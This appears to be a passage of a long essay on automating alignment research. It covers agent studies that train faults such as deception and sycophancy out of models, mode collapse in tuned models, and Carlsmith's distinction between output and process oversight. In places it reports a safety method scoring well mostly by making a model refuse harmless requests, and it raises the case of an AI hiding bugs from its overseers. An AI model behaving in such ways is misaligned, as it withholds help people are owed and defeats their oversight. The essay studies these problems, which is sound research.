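Wen and colleagues found that nine agents that could read each other's results didn't divide up the work unless someone told them to. In one condition, each agent started with a different and deliberately vague direction, such as using tools for studying the model's internal workings, or giving some training examples more weight than others. In the other, the agents chose for themselves and soon settled on a few kinds of method, especially self-training, in which a model learns from its own predictions. They made slower progress than the directed agents and ended with a lower score, though it was still almost triple the researchers' 0.23.

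Wen and colleagues tracked the crowding by having Claude sort each idea into one of eleven families, then computing the entropy, which measures how evenly the agents were spread across the families. If nine agents work on nine different families, the entropy is about 3.2 bits. If six work on self-training and the other three each work on a different family, it is about 1.4 bits, and if all nine work on self-training, it is zero. Entropy stayed high in the directed team and fell sharply in the undirected one.

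A phrase or two of human direction per agent, at the start of hundreds of hours of work, made a noticeable difference, but more direction didn't help further. In development runs, agents did worse when people made them follow a fixed sequence of steps, or when they had to choose from a long list of specific ideas that Claude had written in advance. The list hurt partly because it leaned towards self-training. All nine agents were copies of one tuned model, so some of the sameness may come from the model. Each condition had only one team of nine, so the difference in score could partly be luck.

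### Ten faults in existing models

In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures* (August 2026), Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents running Claude Opus 4.8 try to train ten faults out of small tuned models. These faults, which today's models already have, included sycophancy (the habit of agreeing with a user's false statements), deception, inventing facts, and obeying instructions hidden in a document.

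For each fault, four agents first surveyed the literature. Five more then worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each wrote a short paper describing a method, then trained the model with it for about half an hour on one processor, received a score and started again. The agents couldn't copy answers from a more capable model.

The evaluators scored methods for each fault on three to five public benchmarks. For each benchmark, they measured the share of the gap between the untrained model's score and a perfect score that the method closed, then took the geometric mean of these shares. A method that closes 60, 40 and 10 percent of the gap on three benchmarks scores about 29 percent, while the ordinary average would be about 37 percent. A method that makes no improvement on one of the benchmarks scores zero overall. This makes it hard to win by doing very well on a single benchmark.

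Scores rose for all ten faults. For sycophancy, the best method closed 26 percent of the distance overall. The method was to find a direction in the model's internal activity associated with agreeing, push a copy of the model away from it, and train the original to answer as the copy did. For each fault, there was one benchmark the agents never saw, and the top method beat the untrained model on that benchmark too. The improvement also held on models 1.8 to 4.7 times as large, and mostly held when another model played a user trying to provoke the bad behaviour over several turns.

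Every winning method made the model worse at following precise instructions, by 9.5 to 12 points for five of the faults. These methods still passed the study's check on general ability because it used only a few hundred questions per benchmark and could only detect drops larger than about 11 to 13 points. Chen and colleagues say the check rules out a collapse in general ability but could miss a smaller decline.

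The study compared the agents with 28 researchers, who averaged two and a half years' experience in technical AI safety and had each written a paper on at least one of the ten faults. The researchers submitted 30 ideas covering seven of the faults, spending up to eight hours on each idea. The study team then implemented the ideas. For all seven faults, the agents' best method beat the best human idea, and the agents took an average of 6.4 hours to get ahead.

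Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest. The human researchers wrote one proposal and never saw a result, while the agents could try a method, see its score and adjust it. The agents' figure is also the highest of about 150 scored methods, compared with about four human ideas per fault. If all the methods were equally good and their scores differed only by random error, the highest of 150 scores would typically be about 2.6 standard deviations above the average, and the highest of four only about 1. Researchers at the leading companies might also have had better ideas, or more reason to work hard on them.

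The study is stronger evidence that agents can search cheaply than that they think of better methods. An agent cost about $4 an hour to run, not counting the processors it used for training, while the researchers were paid $150 an hour. At that rate, the two researchers in the weak-to-strong study would have cost about $16,800 for seven eight-hour days each, slightly less than the $18,000 spent on the agents. The agents in that study reached a higher score but saved no money, so the saving depends on the problem.

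Chen and colleagues also had an agent, Claude Sonnet 5, work on an early version of Claude Opus 4.8 that had received some but not most of its alignment training. This went better than the earlier trial on Sonnet 4. The agent spent about 60 hours designing training data, and the best of its more than 50 attempts scored 65 percent on an automated audit of all ten faults. The released Opus 4.8, after Anthropic's full training, scored 72 percent. This time the agent developed its method on the model it was meant to improve, so the method didn't have to carry over from a much smaller one. But the agent was also trying to raise the score on this particular audit, so the comparison with the released model somewhat favors the agent.

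### Human ideas as starting points

The agents in this study converged even more than the undirected ones in the weak-to-strong study. For sycophancy, 98 percent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, an approach from a 2023 paper. For power seeking, 95 percent trained the model on pairs of better and worse answers. Chen and colleagues attribute this convergence to the agents' tendency to adopt whichever method dominated the literature on a given fault.

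Different starting points didn't help this time. Thirty runs that each began from a researcher's idea did about as well as 30 runs in which the agents chose their own. In a separate test on jailbreaks, which are prompts that trick a model into helping with harmful requests, teams of five agents that started from five different human ideas tried more varied methods than the other teams at first, but the difference had gone within about 20 methods. By the second half of the run, the entropy across method families was near 0.4 bits, roughly equivalent to 92 percent of the methods belonging to one family and the rest to another.

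The two studies may disagree partly because they gave agents different kinds of help. Wen and colleagues gave them vague directions, while Chen and colleagues gave them complete proposals that they had to implement before moving on. The later agents also began with a shared survey of the field, which may already have given them what a direction would. The jailbreak test had only seven teams of each kind. Both studies clearly show that agents drift towards the same methods, but the evidence that preventing this improves the result is much weaker.

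Requiring novelty had mixed effects. Chen and colleagues ran two further searches in which an agent could try a method only if another model judged it surprising enough. That model rated the winning methods as more novel than both the earlier winners and the human ideas, and they scored at least as well as the earlier winners. In the multi-turn audit, the new method for power seeking was much safer than the one from the ordinary search, but the new method for sycophancy was worse.

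### Open questions without a score

Agents had produced accepted papers before these studies. In 2025, a system called AI Scientist-v2 wrote three papers for a conference workshop, and one of them scored above the acceptance threshold. But generating papers takes little effort, and review is noisy. If each paper has a 10 percent chance of getting in, someone who submits 20 has an 88 percent chance of getting at least one accepted.

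*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) describes a test meant to be stricter. The team took the main question from each of two papers that researchers had submitted to NeurIPS, a leading machine learning conference, but not yet made public. One question, from researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, was about the characters that language models take on and how to control them, a subject close to janus's. The other was about detecting when the data fed to a model no longer resembles its training data. For each question, an agent had six days, $3,000 to spend on running the model, and additional money for experiments. One of the original authors then reviewed the agent's paper.

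The papers scored 2 and 1 on a scale from 1 to 6, both clear rejections. The reviewers found the data poorly chosen, the conclusions unsupported and the writing very hard to follow.

The agents had enough computing skill and enough initial ideas, but they still failed. They fixed broken machines, ran hundreds of experiments and used hundreds of hours of processor time without help, although nine of eleven collaborators had predicted that they would get stuck on errors. Both reviewers said that the agents' opening hypotheses resembled their own early approaches.

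The agents did worse once those hypotheses ran into difficulty. The agent studying characters planned about 42 hours of exploration but settled on an approach after five. The other agent considered six approaches, dropped them all within 14 hours after small tests, and then argued in its paper that the kind of detector it had been looking for could not exist. Viet Nguyen, who reviewed that paper, called this "a huge leap". Automated reviewers repeatedly told the agents that their drafts weren't good enough and pointed out many of the problems that the human reviewers later raised. The agents responded by adding caveats and claiming less. Neither started again, although both finished with more than half of the $3,000 unspent.

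One result did interest a reviewer. Earlier work had shown that training a model on a narrow set of harmful answers can make it behave badly in general. The agent found that training on only the style of such answers didn't have this effect.

Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that an agent had written them. The reviewers had also answered the same questions themselves, so they may have preferred their own approach. Several members of the core team had publicly doubted that AI would soon automate AI research, and they disclose this as a possible source of bias. The agents also had much less time than the original authors, who spent months. But the reviewers objected mainly to the agents' choices, and an agent that leaves most of its budget unused might not have used more time well.

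The main runs used Claude Opus 4.8. A repeat of the data question with GPT-5.6 Sol and OpenAI's agent software went wrong in similar ways, except that this agent spent its $3,000 in just over two days. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* lists a November 2026 test of two newer models, Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra, on the institute's real work.

Opus 4.8 also powered the agents that reduced all ten faults in the study by Chen and colleagues. Since the same model did well at one kind of research and badly at the other, the difference probably comes from the task. When a program could score the results, an agent could try 150 methods and keep the best one. The open questions had no such score, so the agent had no automatic way to determine which abandoned hypothesis was worth another week of work.

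### What the laboratories report about themselves

Anthropic and OpenAI have both published figures suggesting that agents already do a large share of their research. Both companies produced these figures themselves.

The Anthropic R&D Automation Index uses a scale from Epoch AI, and Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains its levels. At level 0, a person does the work without AI. At level 3, AI does large parts of a task under close human direction. At level 4, AI completes most of a task from a general instruction while a person supervises. At level 5, AI does the work with no person involved. Anthropic says that AI "leads" the work when it reaches level 4. By this measure, Claude led 26 percent of the company's AI research and development in August 2026, up from less than 1 percent in February. More than 90 percent was at level 3 or above, and none of the work Anthropic measured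 was at level 5.

People still closely directed most of this work, but the part that resembled delegation to a research agent had grown very quickly.

The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built the index. Anthropic drew about 15,000 tasks from internal messages and documents from July 2026 and grouped them into 542 categories at different levels of detail. Claude investigated how people and AI had done each kind of task, and a separate copy of Claude rated the level of AI involvement, so Claude was rating its own contribution. The index measures how much of the work AI does, not the quality of that work.

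Work records are at least better evidence than staff impressions. METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report that relied on a staff survey about automation, and concluded that the survey provided little evidence, partly because of its small sample and the framing of its questions.

Alignment research may make up very little of the work behind the 26 percent. In one week in July, about 6 percent of the computing power Anthropic used for AI research and development went to safety, as did about 12 percent of the AI-driven portion. Raj reports in *AI is now building AI* that the company cautions that safety research can take a lot of time without needing much computing power, so these shares may understate the effort. But they give some reason to take seriously Leike's old concern that automation would speed up AI progress more than alignment.

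OpenAI announced in September 2026 that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. By March 2028, it aims to have an automated AI researcher that works on deep learning and alignment under human supervision.

OpenAI also reported about three days of agent work for each day of a human researcher's work. Kahn (2026), in *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work*, calls this three days of "research output". eWeek's *OpenAI’s AI Research Intern Is Here* more cautiously interprets the ratio as a measure of how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace. The cautious reading seems right, because a count of agent workdays would include the days that agents in the Princeton study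 spent on two papers nobody wanted.

OpenAI's definition also covers only "well-defined" work, so it doesn't require an intern to notice that a project needs a new approach. Such an intern could still have carried out most of the individual experiments in all three studies.

### Which parts of alignment research the tests cover

Wentworth had argued that the hard part of his work was turning an informal idea into something he could define or measure. In the two successful studies, people did that part before the agents started. They chose weak-to-strong supervision as a model of supervising superhuman systems and PGR as the measure, and they decided which benchmarks would stand for deception or sycophancy. The agents then looked for methods that raised the score.

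Chen and colleagues show how much depends on those choices. When they scored a team of agents on a single benchmark for hidden instructions, the team's best method closed 71 percent of the gap. On two other benchmarks meant to measure the same fault, the method closed 2 percent of the gap on one and made the model worse on the other. In a week-long search on a larger model, the highest-scoring method scored more than twice as high as the eventual winner. It lost only because the researchers had added a check for models that refuse too many harmless requests. Without that check, the agents would have delivered a model that looked safer mostly because it was less willing to help.

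Agents also need a score to work towards, and some faults have no benchmark because they are new or were too slight to measure in earlier models. Other faults may appear only after a model has worked on something for days, which would leave time for far fewer than 150 attempts. Chen and colleagues list both as limits of this kind of automation.

Explaining a fault is a separate task from fixing it. The researcher who wanted to know why models agree with false statements could now ask agents to train a small model not to do so, and the agents would probably have some success within two days. Their papers would include an explanation, but the score doesn't depend on whether it is right. A method can work for reasons its inventor has misunderstood, and then nobody knows when it will stop working.

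Anthropic hopes to use weak-to-strong supervision to extend the work to problems that are harder to measure. If agents found a training method that worked across many subjects, people could use it to train models to judge research that has no score, such as a project plan. This is a sensible reason to have started with weak-to-strong supervision, but it also makes the disappointing results more important. A method whose score halves when it moves from mathematics to code isn't yet reliable enough for training models to judge research plans, where a mistaken verdict could easily go unnoticed.

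The Princeton study comes closest to the rest of alignment research, but experiments could still answer its questions, and only one of them had much to do with alignment. None of the three studies gave an agent a problem like defining what it would mean for a future system to be deceptive, or judging whether an argument about such a system was sound. Demski wanted help with this kind of work but got garbage from the assistants of 2023. The models have improved a great deal since then, but these studies don't show whether they have become better at such conceptual work.

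## Does tuning remove the variety that research ideas need?

The agents in both fellowship studies all ran on tuned models, and they drifted towards the same few methods. janus had noticed a similar narrowing in answers to single questions in November 2022. *Mysteries of mode collapse* compares davinci, the original GPT-3 base model, with text-davinci-002, a tuned model from OpenAI. When janus asked "Are bugs real?", davinci's replies varied widely, while the tuned model almost always replied that there is no one answer. The tuned model also often gave its next token a probability above 99 percent.

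janus called this mode collapse, after a common failure in an older kind of generative network. If it happens on research questions too, it undermines the main reason for using Loom.

When janus asked for a random whole number between 0 and 100, the base model davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with slightly more on 42, while the tuned model text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. When the prompt described someone rolling a fair die, the tuned model favoured the highest number.

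Raising the temperature didn't help. At 1.4 the answers barely changed, and at 1.9 they turned into gibberish before they departed from the usual message. A made-up example shows why. Suppose the most likely token has a probability of 99 percent, ten sensible alternatives share 0.9 percent, and 10,000 nonsensical tokens share the remaining 0.1 percent. At a temperature of 1.4, the most likely token still has about 86 percent, while the alternatives share 6 percent and the nonsensical tokens 9 percent. At 1.9, the most likely token falls to 30 percent, but the alternatives share only 8 percent and the nonsensical tokens share 62 percent.

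Editing the text didn't reliably help either. When janus rewrote part of an answer and let the model continue, the model adapted to the change for a sentence or two and then usually returned to its original conclusion, in one case word for word. janus called such endings attractors and found none in the base model.

Text-davinci-002 could still produce variety in some settings. When janus presented the request for a random number as a Python session, the tuned model's numbers were spread more evenly than davinci's. Starting the prompt with a few examples in which each answer differed from the one before also helped.

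### What kind of training causes it

janus blamed reinforcement learning from human feedback, which the post's original title named as the cause. Later that month, several sources told janus that OpenAI hadn't trained text-davinci-002 that way. A comment on *Update to mysteries of mode collapse* describes what OpenAI had done instead. It had continued ordinary next-token training on answers that people had written and on model outputs that people had rated 7 out of 7. janus had discussed the model's behaviour with dozens of people over several months, and nobody had corrected the mistake.

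OpenAI did use reinforcement learning for the next version, text-davinci-003, and a researcher at Conjecture tested it in March 2023. *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse* reports that this model did not especially favor 97, and that on another prompt the base model, davinci, was the least varied of the three. One of janus's other examples also looked weaker. text-davinci-002 had kept ending a story about a chatbot's lawyer with the lawyer walking out, but davinci also had someone leave in six of ten attempts, although at a low temperature.

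Commenters objected that the post measured variety one token at a time. A model can vary its wording and still reach the same outcome every time. Paul Christiano had told janus about an extreme case at OpenAI, in which a model trained too hard to write positive text ended every story with a wedding party. Those stories might still have scored as varied on a token-level measure. One commenter had spent an evening generating Japanese verse and found text-davinci-003 far more repetitive than text-davinci-002.

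Later evidence suggests that the training method matters less to variety than people assumed in 2022. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) follows the Olmo 3 models, whose developers released a copy from every stage of training, through three sequences of tuning. Across 13 models and 15 tasks, the same method had different effects on variety depending on the training data. The loss of variety was in the models' weights and didn't come from making a model write out its reasoning before it answers.

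Both of OpenAI's methods judged one answer at a time, so neither rewarded a model for giving an answer that differed from its others. This is usually right for factual questions. If a model estimates an 80 percent chance that a claim is true, people want it to say "probably" every time, rather than "yes" four times out of five and "no" the fifth. But this consistency is unhelpful when someone wants ten different hypotheses.

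### When variety pays

If each of *N* independent samples has a probability *p* of containing a good idea, the probability that at least one does is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. With *p* at 5 percent, a single sample probably won't contain a good idea, but 50 samples will contain at least one about 92 percent of the time.

Someone still has to read all 50 samples and recognise the good ones. If a researcher accepts 90 percent of the good ideas and mistakenly accepts 10 percent of the bad ones, she will keep about seven of the 50 on average, and only about two of those will be good.

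The formula also assumes that the samples are independent, and mode collapse breaks that assumption. If 50 samples contain only five different ideas, the chance of finding a good one falls from 92 percent to 23 percent.

But tuning may also make each idea better. If a tuned model has only five different ideas to offer but each has a 20 percent chance of being good, at least one will be good 67 percent of the time. A base model whose ideas are good 5 percent of the time would need 22 independent samples to match that. So measuring a loss of variety isn't enough to tell which model is more useful, because that also depends on how good the individual ideas are and how many of them someone can check.

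### Writing essays with each kind of model

*Does Writing with Language Models Reduce Content Diversity?* (Padmakumar and He, 2023) reports the controlled experiment closest to janus's way of working, which used a simple kind of curation. Padmakumar and He hired 38 experienced writers to produce short argumentative essays on ten topics, such as what students most need to learn at school. In each session, a writer wrote three essays on different topics, one alone, one with davinci and one with text-davinci-003, in random order. Pressing a key brought up five continuations, and the writer could accept one, edit it or ignore them all. The experiment produced 300 essays, ten on each topic in each condition, so the writers averaged two to three sessions each.

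| | Alone | With davinci | With text-davinci-003 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similarity to other essays on the topic (0 to 1) | 0.154 | 0.158 | 0.166 |
| Share of main points that were distinct | 94% | 93% | 88% |
| Share of the text written by the model | None | 36% | 32% |

Essays written with the tuned model were significantly more alike than the others, while those written with davinci didn't differ significantly from essays people wrote alone. The writers used both models about equally, accepting around 70 percent of the suggestions they asked for. Their own sentences didn't become more alike with either model. The difference came from the tuned model's text, because its five suggestions resembled one another nearly twice as closely as davinci's.

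The finished essays scored only 8 percent higher on similarity than essays written alone. People wrote about two thirds of the text and chose which suggestions to keep, which probably restored some variety. They spent only about 15 minutes on each essay, so the experiment can't show what happens to someone who uses the same model every day for a year. Padmakumar and He also didn't measure how good the essays' arguments were.

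The comparison is flawed because OpenAI built text-davinci-003 from code-davinci-002, not from davinci, as commenters had pointed out to the researcher at Conjecture. Some of the difference could therefore come from training unrelated to human feedback. This probably doesn't explain the whole result, because janus had found that the two base models behaved very similarly when asked for random numbers.

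### Random numbers, games and poems

A later study, *Base Models Beat Aligned Models at Randomness and Creativity* (West and Potts, 2025), avoided that problem by comparing one base model with four tuned versions of it. The study used Meta's Llama 3.1 in two sizes, 8 and 70 billion parameters.

They first asked each model 1,500 times for a random whole number from 0 to 10, a test much like janus's. The base models answered 7 slightly more often than other numbers. The tuned models answered 7 so often that their answers were roughly ten times further from an even spread than the base models' answers, and Meta's own tuned version answered 7 most of the time.

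When the models had to produce ten numbers in one answer, the tuned models spread them much more evenly than the base models did, by avoiding repeats. Ten random draws from eleven numbers usually include about three repeats, as the base models' lists did, but the tuned models' lists most often had none. Avoiding repeats is a fault when generating random numbers, but it's useful when listing hypotheses.

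West and Potts also had the models play hide-and-seek against a program that could see their probabilities and always searched the most likely place. A perfectly unpredictable player would have won about 85 percent of the rounds. The larger base model won 76 percent, while its tuned versions won between 31 and 53 percent. The best tuned version had learned only from example answers, without reinforcement learning. This is the opposite of what the researcher at Conjecture found with OpenAI's models, and another sign that the tuning method alone doesn't determine how much variety is lost.

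In the last test, which was closer to creative work, people compared four-line poems on four everyday subjects. The base model and two of the tuned models each wrote five poems per subject. The base model wrote the most original poem on all four subjects, which would happen about once in 80 tries if the models were equally original. But it never wrote the most pleasant poem, and it wrote people's overall favourite on only one subject. Across all the poems, people's preferences correlated somewhat with pleasantness and hardly at all with originality.

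This suggests one way tuning could reduce variety. If people prefer pleasant, familiar writing and developers train models on those preferences, the unusual poems will gradually disappear. The same could happen to research ideas if the people who rate them prefer explanations they already know. But originality is a virtue in itself in a poem, whereas an original hypothesis about why models agree with false statements may be wrong.

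Tuning still seems to reduce variety in newer and larger models. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) compares base models of several sizes with their developers' own tuned versions, using stories that begin "Once upon a time". Stories from larger tuned models generally varied less in content.

### How well each kind of model imitates people

janus also used GPT-3 to imitate particular alignment researchers and readers' comments on unpublished posts. That requires a model to predict what people would write, mistakes included, and base models still seem to be better at this.

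Binz, Akata and colleagues (2026) collected transcripts of hundreds of psychology experiments for *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. The experiments had 208,021 participants, who gave about 26 million responses. The researchers showed each transcript to the models and recorded the probability each model assigned to the participant's next response. They scored the models with −log *p*, the same penalty that developers use to train base models, so a model did better when it assigned a higher probability to the actual response.

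Base models predicted people better than their tuned versions did in almost every direct comparison, across three families of models. The average difference was 0.11 standard deviations for models tuned to follow instructions and 0.14 for those tuned to reason. Both are small, since by a common convention even 0.2 counts as small. But in Alibaba's Qwen family, the gap widened from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, while the base models' own predictions kept improving.

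A loss of variety explains only part of this. After tuning, the models' top choice matched the participant's less often, which would not have happened if tuning had only increased the probability of the same top answers. So tuning also changed which answers the models ranked as most likely. No temperature setting can reverse that, because temperature doesn't change how the tokens are ranked by probability.

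*Alignment Makes Language Models Normative, Not Descriptive* reports a similar result for bargaining, negotiation and other multi-round games. Across 120 pairs of base and tuned models and more than 10,000 human decisions, the base model predicted people's choices better by nearly ten to one. Tuned models did better in simple situations with clear rules.

These results support the simulator idea that janus proposed in 2022, but only some of the uses that janus made of it. Binz and colleagues also gave the models details about each participant, such as age, nationality and education, but this made almost no difference to the predictions of either base or tuned models. Those details reveal far less about someone than a hundred forum posts do, so an imitation of a well-known researcher may still work better. Centaur, a model tuned on some of the same kind of data, predicted people's responses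 better even in experiments it had never seen. So further training can make a model more like people if developers train it for that purpose.

### Solving a problem in many attempts

In mathematics, a program can check the answer, so researchers can measure whether variety leads to correct answers. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They gave each model many attempts at a problem, more than a thousand in some tests, and measured pass@*k*, the share of problems that a model solves at least once in *k* attempts.

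The trained models did better with one attempt at each problem, but the base models overtook them with tens or hundreds of attempts. On the Minerva benchmark, a base model with 32 billion parameters solved about 9 percent more of the problems than its trained version when both had 128 attempts.

As a simplified example, suppose a trained model always solves the same 60 of 100 problems and never the other 40, while the base model has a 20 percent chance per attempt on each of 90 problems. With one attempt per problem, the trained model solves 60 and the base model about 18. With five attempts, both solve about 60, and with ten, the base model solves about 80.

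Yue and colleagues concluded that this training reduces the number of attempts a model needs to find solutions it could already reach, but adds no new ones. In one training run, the share of problems solved at the first attempt rose from 26 to 43 percent, while the share solved within 256 attempts fell. Even when they raised the trained model's temperature until its output was as unpredictable as the base model's, it did worse than the base model over many attempts. By contrast, a small model trained on the written solutions of a much stronger one solved more problems than its base model at every number of attempts.

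The tests on code and images gave similar results, but their reinforcement learning started from models already tuned to follow instructions. Only the mathematics tests compare a true base model with a tuned one.

Several groups have since challenged the conclusion. One objection is that a model can reach the right answer through bad reasoning, and is more likely to do so when it gets more attempts. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) counts a problem as solved only if another model also approves the reasoning, and reports that the base model often reached correct answers by flawed steps. Yue and colleagues had anticipated this objection and checked some solutions by hand. Of the 25 hardest grade-school problems that their base model solved, 24 had at least one sound solution, compared with 23 of 25 for the trained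 model. This is reassuring for those problems, but the sample is small and covers only easy mathematics.

Other researchers accept that pass@*k* falls at large *k* but explain it differently. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) tracks individual problems during training. The model learned to solve some problems that the base model couldn't solve in 256 attempts but stopped solving others that the base model could, so the total hid real gains. Training only on problems that the model had failed in all eight practice attempts produced a model that solved more problems within 256 attempts than the base model did. The losses tended to come from more practice on problems the model could already solve.

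*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) explains how a model can reach new solutions by executing familiar steps more reliably. If a proof takes 40 steps and a model gets each one right 80 percent of the time, it will complete the proof about once in 7,500 attempts. At 95 percent per step, it will succeed about once in eight. The model may have learned no new step, but anyone who can run a few hundred attempts can now easily get a proof that they would probably not have found before.

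*When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) provides the most detailed measurements, including tests on 3,000 new problems with up to 4,096 attempts at each. Reinforcement learning improved average performance at nearly every level of difficulty. But on 2 to 3 percent of the problems that the base model could solve, the trained model kept repeating the same wrong answer. Because of those problems, it fell behind the base model from about 200 attempts onwards. A model tuned only on example solutions stayed ahead of the base model throughout.

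*There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), a theoretical paper, attributes the conflicting results to one rule. Whether the base model overtakes the trained model depends on whether training reduces the chance of solving the hardest problems that the base model occasionally solves. Developers can design the training to avoid this. In *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026), a teacher guides the model on problems at or beyond its limit before reinforcement learning starts. The resulting models outperformed their base models with one attempt and with 256.

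So tuned models do sometimes fall behind their base models over many attempts, but this isn't inevitable. In the test with 3,000 problems, a person who read 50 answers and stopped would have done better with the trained model. The base model was ahead only after hundreds of answers, which would take a program to check. Yue and colleagues used pass@*k* with many attempts to find out what a model is capable of, not to measure how useful it is in practice.

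### Getting variety from a tuned model

A researcher who prefers a tuned model for its reliability can also ask it for variety directly. One method is verbalized sampling, in which the model lists several answers with a probability for each, and a program picks from the list according to those probabilities. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) explains the reasoning behind it. People who rate answers tend to prefer familiar ones, which pushes a tuned model towards its single most typical answer. A request for a list with probabilities has no single typical answer, so the model has to include some less typical ones.

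The list may matter more than the probabilities. *No Single Best Model for Diversity* (2026) tests verbalized sampling on simple questions with many possible answers. With up to 100 answers, GPT-4o covered 93 percent of the possibilities when simply asked for as many as possible, and 78 percent with the original verbalized sampling prompt. For a small Llama model, the figures were 92 and 89 percent. With the rest of the prompt unchanged, asking for probabilities changed the result by at most about six points in either direction. A list also makes use of tuned models' tendency to avoid repetition, which West and Potts had observed with random numbers.

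Asking for lists doesn't fully restore the lost variety in longer writing. In the experiment with stories, the researchers asked tuned models for several stories at once and also had them brainstorm ideas before writing, but the stories were still considerably less varied than the base models'. Naming every animal that begins with B is also much easier than thinking of a hundred explanations for a fault in a language model, because the animals are already in the training text.

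A person can also try to increase variety by giving each agent a different starting direction, which helped in one of the fellowship studies and made no difference in the other. Developers can also change the training. *PRISM* (2026) describes a way to train a model so that a user can switch it between several different good answers on demand. In mathematics and code, this training also kept the model's attempts varied during later reinforcement learning, which matters because a model that tries the same solution every time has nothing new to learn from.

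### Whether the ideas were any good

These experiments all concern essays, poems, puzzles and predictions. The best-known tests of research ideas come from Chenglei Si, Diyi Yang and Tatsunori Hashimoto, who work on language technology at Stanford University.

*Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (2024) describes an experiment in which 49 researchers wrote proposals on topics in their own field, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a tuned model, wrote proposals on the same topics. Other experts judged the proposals without knowing which were the model's. They rated the model's ideas as more novel, at about 5.6 out of 10 against 4.8 for the human ones, though perhaps slightly less feasible.

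The model generated 4,000 short ideas on each topic, but only about 200 remained after a program removed the near-duplicates. Those 200 are still far more than most researchers would consider before choosing a project, even though so much repetition looks like severe mode collapse. If each had an independent 5 percent chance of being good, the list would almost certainly contain several good ideas. The repetition mostly wasted computing time, and the harder job was finding the best ideas among the 200.

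The follow-up study, *The Ideation-Execution Gap* (2025), shows how hard that is. The same team recruited 43 researchers and randomly assigned each of them a proposal written by either a person or the model. Each researcher spent more than 100 hours carrying it out and wrote a short paper, which experts then reviewed. Scores fell for both groups, but much further for the model's ideas, which the first study's reviewers had overrated. On several measures, the human ideas finished ahead.

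A tuned model produced ideas that experts considered more novel than their colleagues', which would be surprising if tuning had destroyed its ability to produce anything new. But novelty on paper was a poor guide to an idea's value, so a base model that scored even higher for novelty wouldn't necessarily lead to better research. Neither study included a base model, and both covered ways to improve language models' performance, which can readily be tested by experiment. But there may be no experiment that could show reviewers had overrated a proposal for defining deception in a future system.

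### How much of the 2022 claim survives

janus was right that tuned models tend to be less varied than base models, and right that temperature doesn't repair this. The first explanation, that reinforcement learning from human feedback was to blame, was wrong for the model that janus had studied and is too simple for later ones. The loss also turned out to be less complete than "collapse" suggests, because a well-chosen prompt can recover part of the variety and different training can preserve more of it.

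To justify working with base models, Kees and janus needed to make the stronger claim that the additional variety contained worthwhile research ideas a tuned model would have missed. Nobody has shown this, and the available evidence gives some reason to doubt it. When the agents in the Princeton study failed, they had started with hypotheses much like those of the original researchers, so a shortage of ideas did not hold them back.

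The claim could still hold in one setting that nobody had in mind in 2022, where agents test the ideas. A person needs a lot of time to read 50 samples, but agents can now implement an idea and score it within an hour, at least for faults that have a benchmark. If a base model suggested many strange methods and agents tried them all, researchers could benefit from the variety without reading the failures. This would also be fairly easy to test. Researchers could have someone skilled write prompts for a base model and for its own tuned version, give both sets of ideas to the same agents, and compare the best methods on a benchmark that the agents never saw.

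## What a person can check in each way of working

If agents tested a base model's ideas and a researcher saw only the highest-scoring ones, she would know their scores but very little about how the agents got those results. Joe Carlsmith's *Can we safely automate alignment research* distinguishes output oversight, which means checking the finished result, from process oversight, which means checking how someone or something produced it.

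Someone who wants to know whether a string theory textbook is accurate can try to follow its claims or look into the professors' reputations and the peer review. Most judgements combine the two. In another of Carlsmith's examples, an investigator believes Bob's alibi partly because it is detailed and consistent, and partly because she doubts Bob could invent it. If Bob were superhumanly intelligent, the same story would be much weaker evidence. Similarly, a manager may be good at catching honest mistakes in an employee's code but miss bugs the employee has hidden, so she also needs some reason to think he isn't hiding any.

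Carlsmith's "process" includes the steps of the research, the AI itself and how its developers made it. How many of these steps a person sees depends mostly on who steers the work, but her reasons for trusting whatever wrote the text depend more on the kind of model.

People routinely use process evidence about one another. A researcher reading a colleague's paper usually has good reason to believe the colleague was trying to get it right, not just to please reviewers. Carlsmith points out that such reasons may be harder to find with an AI. An equally careful reading of the same paper therefore justifies less confidence if a model wrote it.

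### What she sees in Loom, in a chat and from an agent

In Loom, the researcher sees every paragraph as the model writes it, along with the alternatives she rejected. When she asked why models agree with false statements, only one of the eight continuations mentioned mistakes common in training text, so she knows that the model seldom went in that direction and that she chose it. She also knows which words she typed herself.

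This is a very complete record of how a text came about, but she can't tell from it whether the text is true. For that she still needs output oversight, which here means running the experiment that the speakers only described.

Her choices can also mislead other readers. If she picks the most convincing of eight paragraphs a hundred times, the finished argument will be more convincing than the model's usual arguments, whether or not it is more accurate. A colleague who receives only the document doesn't see the 700 paragraphs she threw away.

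In a chat, the researcher sees one finished answer and no alternatives unless she asks the assistant to try again. She still decides what happens after each answer, but one answer may contain a whole argument. She can ask the assistant how it reached its conclusion, but the explanation is new text and may not describe how it actually did so.

An agent gives the researcher a result and a log of the commands it ran. An important advantage over Loom is that the experiments took place and she can repeat them. In Anthropic's study of ten faults, people had set the evaluation beforehand, so anyone could score a method without knowing how the agent came up with it.

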